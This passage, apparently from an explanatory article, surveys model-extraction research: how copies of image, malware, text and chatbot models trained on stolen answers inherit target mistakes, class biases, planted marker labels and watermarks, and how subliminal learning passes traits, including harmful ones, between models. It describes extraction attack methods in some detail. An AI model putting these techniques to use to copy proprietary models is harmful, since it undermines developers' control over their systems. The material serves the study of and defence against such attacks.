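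Raj and colleagues also point out that their best gallbladder copy was 77% accurate, compared with 70% and 68% for two radiologists. The copy was more sensitive than either radiologist but less specific. It cleared 76% of the patients without cancer, while the radiologists cleared 87% and 81%.

### Mistakes that a target makes on purpose

Some of a target's mistakes follow from its developer's choice about which errors matter. For example, Orekondy and colleagues copied a classifier of diabetic eye disease whose largest training class had 30 times as many images as its smallest. To compensate, they weighted each image in inverse proportion to the size of its class when they trained the target, which raised its accuracy by about eight points. They trained the copies without this weighting.

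Suppose 22 scans look alike, 20 from the largest class, "healthy", and 2 from the smallest, "severe". Without class weights, the best answer for all 22 is "healthy". If each healthy scan has a weight of 1/30 and each severe scan has a weight of 1, the healthy scans total 0.67 and the severe scans total 2, so the target learns to answer "severe". A copy trained on the target's labels learns the same answer without needing class weights.

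Twenty of those 22 stolen labels are wrong when judged by the original labels. A copier who "corrected" them would undo the developer's adjustment and get a copy that misses severe disease. Someone who views the target as a fallible annotator would treat these deliberate answers as noise.

The results show some sign of the effect. Orekondy and colleagues compared training on the target's probabilities with training on the original labels for the same retinal images, and the probabilities worked better. They attribute this to the steadying influence of soft labels when classes are uneven. The weights built into the target's answers could also explain it, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

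A copy learns such an adjustment only where the answers to its queries show it. The gallbladder target detected 93% of cancers, but the plain copy's sensitivity was a third lower.

### When positives are very rare

Malware detection is harder to score than medicine, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. A product that flags even 1% of harmless files would be unusable on a computer with a million of them. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing Malware Classifiers and AVs at Low False Positive Conditions*, argue that research on model extraction had paid too little attention to keeping false positives low. Their best copies of stand-alone malware classifiers agreed with the targets on up to 99% of files, after training on less than 4% as much data as the targets had used. Their copies of antivirus products agreed with the targets less often.

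The significance of 99% agreement depends on how common malware is in the test set. In a hypothetical test set of 100,000 files, 1,000 are malicious. The target detects 900 of them and wrongly flags 99 harmless files.

| | Target | Copy that flags nothing | Copy that flags 1,000 extra harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files missed | 100 (10%) | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (10%) |
| Harmless files flagged | 99 (0.1%) | 0 (0%) | 1,099 (1.1%) |
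| Agreement with target | – | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The two copies have the same fidelity, but one is useless as a detector and the other raises eleven times as many false alarms as its target. If half the test set were malware, 99% agreement would be much stronger evidence that a copy matches its target on malware, since the two could differ on at most 2% of the malicious files. False-positive and false-negative rates don't depend on the share of malware in the test set, because each is measured on only one kind of file.

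Stolen positive labels are less reliable when positives are rare, as with class B in the earlier example. If only 100 of the 100,000 files were malicious, the same target would detect 90 of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless files, so more than half of its "malicious" labels would be wrong.

A copier can try to limit the imbalance while collecting labels. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), a paper on copying interpretable models, sets a minimum and a maximum number of samples for each class, because frequently predicted classes might otherwise dominate the set. Reaching the minimum could take a very large number of queries for a class as rare as malware.

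*Breaking the Black Box* (2026), a paper on antivirus systems, warns that a copy with high agreement may still miss the fine detail of the target's boundary. Ordinary test files may rarely fall close enough to the boundary to reveal the difference.

### Text classifiers and nonsense queries

Text allows a stricter test of what a copy can learn from unrelated queries, because the copier can send meaningless strings of words. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) sent either random words or altered Wikipedia passages to several targets built on BERT, an early pre-trained language model from Google.

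Two of the tasks have only two possible answers: whether a film review is positive or negative, and whether the answer to a question is yes or no. In such tasks, a copy that is wrong where the target is wrong must have repeated its mistake. Fidelity minus the copy's accuracy then equals the mistakes it repeated minus those it corrected, and the two together make up the target's error rate. So

mistakes repeated = ½ (fidelity − copy's accuracy + target's error rate).

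The last column applies this formula to the published scores and gives the result as a share of the target's mistakes.

| Task and source of queries | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, random words | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 92.8% | 70% |
| Reviews, Wikipedia | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% | 75% |
| Yes/no questions, Wikipedia | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 62% |
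| Yes/no questions, Wikipedia | 471,350 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% | 75% |

These rates are higher than those for the CIFAR-10 copies, partly because there are only two classes, so two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The change between the last two rows is better evidence of copying, because with 50 times as many queries the copy made fewer errors overall but repeated more of its target's errors. Image copies trained on CINIC-10 showed the same combination.

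The copy could also repeat the target's mistakes because both tend to give the same answer. The more common answer is correct for 62% of the yes/no questions, and a copy that always gave it would repeat every mistake the target made by giving that answer. But a copy should rely less on the common answer as it improves, so this tendency explains a high repeat rate better than a rising one.

Training on hard labels lowered these copies' accuracy only slightly. For the Wikipedia queries, replacing the target's probabilities with its top answer lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Copies of image classifiers lost much more accuracy when their queries were unrelated photographs. When a text classifier has only two or three classes, its probabilities add less information beyond its top answer.

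#### A class for everything else

The most uneven labels came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a model either finds the answer to a question in a passage or returns "no answer" if the passage doesn't contain one. A third of the target's training questions were unanswerable, but the target returned "no answer" for 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries and 97.2% of the random-word queries. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

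| | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Copy, random words | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Copy, Wikipedia | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a model that always replied "no answer" would score around 50, slightly more than the copy trained on random words. On SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, a copy trained on random words scored 79.1 and its target scored 90.6. The two tests differ in more than label balance, but the drop from 79.1 to 26.6 on answerable questions is far larger than any effect of imbalance in the image experiments.

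The target's "no answer" labels were mostly correct, because random words seldom form a real question. A target with a class for everything else can put unrelated queries there and reveal very little, unlike the pet classifier, which has to label a sofa as one of its three animals. Krishna and colleagues noted that a copier could discard some of the "no answer" labels. That would even out the classes, but only 2,800 of 100,000 random-word queries would have any other label.

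Class frequencies also depended on the queries in a three-class task, where the target labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the target almost never predicted that one followed from the other, and the copy scored 52%. When the second sentence was a shuffled version of the first, the target usually predicted that it followed, and the copy scored 56%. Pairs that differed in three words tended to produce balanced labels, and the copy scored 76%.

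Balanced labels don't explain all of this gain of 20 points or more. Changing a few words in a sentence also shows which words alter the target's answer, which comparing two unrelated sentences can't do. To isolate the effect of label frequencies, someone would have to deliberately unbalance the labels of the near-identical pairs.

#### What a nonsense label contains

Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD 1.1 targets that differed only in random seed. The overlap between their answers averaged 90.4 on real test questions, but fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. The label a target gives a nonsense query therefore depends largely on the randomness of its training run.

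Copies trained on queries where the five targets agreed were better than copies trained on the same number of queries where they disagreed. This makes sense for a copier who wants accuracy, because the answers all five share probably reflect the task. Someone who wants to reproduce one particular target would also need the answers peculiar to that target.

People couldn't have supplied most of these labels. Even when all five target models gave the same answer, human annotators matched it exactly only 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 77% on real questions. The labels reflect patterns learned by models trained on the task, which people mostly can't recognize.

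On real questions, stolen labels trained a copy no better than the original answers did. Krishna and colleagues trained a much smaller network on the original SQuAD questions, and it scored 79.6 with the original answers and 79.5 with the target's. The target had trained on those questions, so its answers were probably close to the original ones. Trained on the target's answers to nonsense queries built from Wikipedia, the small network scored 58.9, while a pre-trained BERT copy scored 86.1. Such queries seem to work mainly for a copy already pre-trained on the language.

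#### Wrong labels inserted at random

A copy can learn mistakes that follow no rule. To mark stolen models, Krishna and colleagues had the three-class target return a deliberately wrong answer to one query in a thousand. The copy gave the planted answer on 53% of those queries after three passes through the data, and on 87% after ten. A copy trained without planted answers gave the same wrong labels only 3% of the time.

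The copy's test accuracy fell only slightly, from 77.8% without the planted answers to 77.3% and 76.8% with them. It had memorised the wrong labels individually and learned no general rule from them. One wrong label in a thousand can't do much harm anyway, so the experiment doesn't show much about the effect of a larger share. The result does fit the earlier distinction between random slips and systematic mistakes.

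### What replaces class frequencies in free text

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes. It writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token is in effect a label from a vocabulary of many thousands. When a copy trains on the answer *y*_1, …, *y*_n to a prompt *x*, the loss is

−Σ_t log *q*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_1, …, *y*_t−1),

where *q* is the probability that the copy gives to the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far.

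An answer's length affects how much it counts in training. Suppose a copier collects 900 answers of 20 tokens each and 100 refusals of 180 tokens each. Refusals make up a tenth of the answers but half of the tokens, so a loss summed over all tokens gives them half of the weight. Averaging the loss within each answer first would reduce their weight to a tenth.

Refusals resemble the "no answer" label in SQuAD 2.0, since each one replaces an answer that would have given the copier information about the subject. A chatbot that declines one question about a topic will also often decline similar ones. A copy can learn this pattern from a modest number of examples, just as it would learn to mislabel rabbits seen from behind if the target consistently did so.

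Class frequencies still matter in multiple-choice questions. If a target model favours option A whenever it is unsure, the stolen labels contain too many A's, and the copy may learn this bias along with the target's knowledge.

A thousand answers from the target contain a thousand examples of its style, such as how it opens a reply or arranges a list, but perhaps only one mention of a given fact. A copy trained on few answers should therefore learn the target's style before its knowledge or its factual mistakes.

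Unlike most image classifiers, chatbots often generate their answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Over many samples, a copy can learn how likely the target was to write each token. This gives the copy some of the information in soft labels, even though the target returns only text.

Earlier work on model extraction in medicine focused on image classifiers. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* reports that existing extraction methods are not effective against models that write radiology reports.

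### Solving the tasks without sounding like the target

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods under matched conditions. Each method had 1,000 queries to copy a target Llama model with 70 billion parameters, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion. Accuracy is an average over six tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Fidelity is the similarity between the copy's and the target's answers to open-ended prompts, where 1 means identical text. Four of the methods show the range of results.

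| Method | Average accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD: full answers | 61.1% | 58.6% | 84.8% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching: parsed answers only | 61.1% | 63.4% | 77.5% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS: full answers, with follow-up questions | 59.1% | 58.5% | 84.1% | 0.349 |
| GAD: trained against a second network | 55.8% | 35.1% | 86.1% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching strips each reply down to the answer before training. Its copy came within 0.1 points of the highest average accuracy among the six methods but had by far the lowest fidelity. Despite the nearly equal averages, it gained about five points on the exam questions and lost seven on the mathematics problems. Removing the working from the replies probably hurts mathematics most.

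Model Leeching also used a learning rate ten times that of SeqKD and twice as many passes through the data. QEDKS, which used the same two settings as Model Leeching but kept the full answers, had the highest fidelity. Its queries were different, but the comparison makes it likely that discarding the surrounding text caused most of the drop in fidelity.

A second experiment supports this. Liu and colleagues paraphrased the target's answers before training, which changes the wording but keeps most of the content. In three comparisons, fidelity fell by more than half, while accuracy fell by 0.1, 2.0 and 3.6 points. Translating the answers into French and back lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points and left almost no fidelity.

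More queries did not reliably improve the copies. As queries rose from 1,000 to 10,000, Model Leeching's accuracy fell sharply. SeqKD's accuracy held steady, but its fidelity fell sharply at 10,000. Copies of image classifiers usually improved or levelled off with more queries.

Neither score measures how much the copies learned about the target's mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter model was already a capable chatbot, so its earlier training probably accounts for much of its accuracy. The fidelity score is higher when the copy's wording is similar to the target's, so a copy could score well while getting different facts wrong than the target does.

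### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from text that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student then showed the same trait. Teachers that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency in the same way, and the effect also appeared when students were trained on computer code or written-out reasoning.

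The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same starting point. When Cloud and colleagues built them on different base models, the trait did not pass between them. They also proved that if both models start from the same parameters and the teacher has moved only slightly from them, a small training step on the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

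They showed the same thing with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student was trained only on images of noise, to match extra outputs of the teacher that did not correspond to any digit. It still recognised more than half of real digits, provided it had started from the teacher's initial parameters. In this case, labels that were meaningless for the task still transferred some of the teacher's ability to perform it.

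Most copiers of a commercial model can't meet that condition because the owner keeps the model's starting parameters private, so they would have to rely on what the answers openly contain. The condition is much easier to meet when a company trains one version of a model on the output of another version, or when two developers start from the same published model.

The 2026 benchmark tested a different kind of trait, hidden statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's text to recognise copies later. A copy that learned everything in its target's answers would reproduce these patterns. Liu and colleagues tried three, and none appeared consistently in the copies. One often left no detectable trace, another gave its clearest signal with QEDKS, and the score for the third sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

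They also tested whether they could recognise copies without any added pattern, by comparing a suspect model's answers with the target's on 508 exam questions. The copies did not consistently resemble the target more than unrelated models did. The test worked for copies made with QEDKS but not for those made with SeqKD or SODA, a related method, even though SeqKD's copy had learned directly from the target's full answers.
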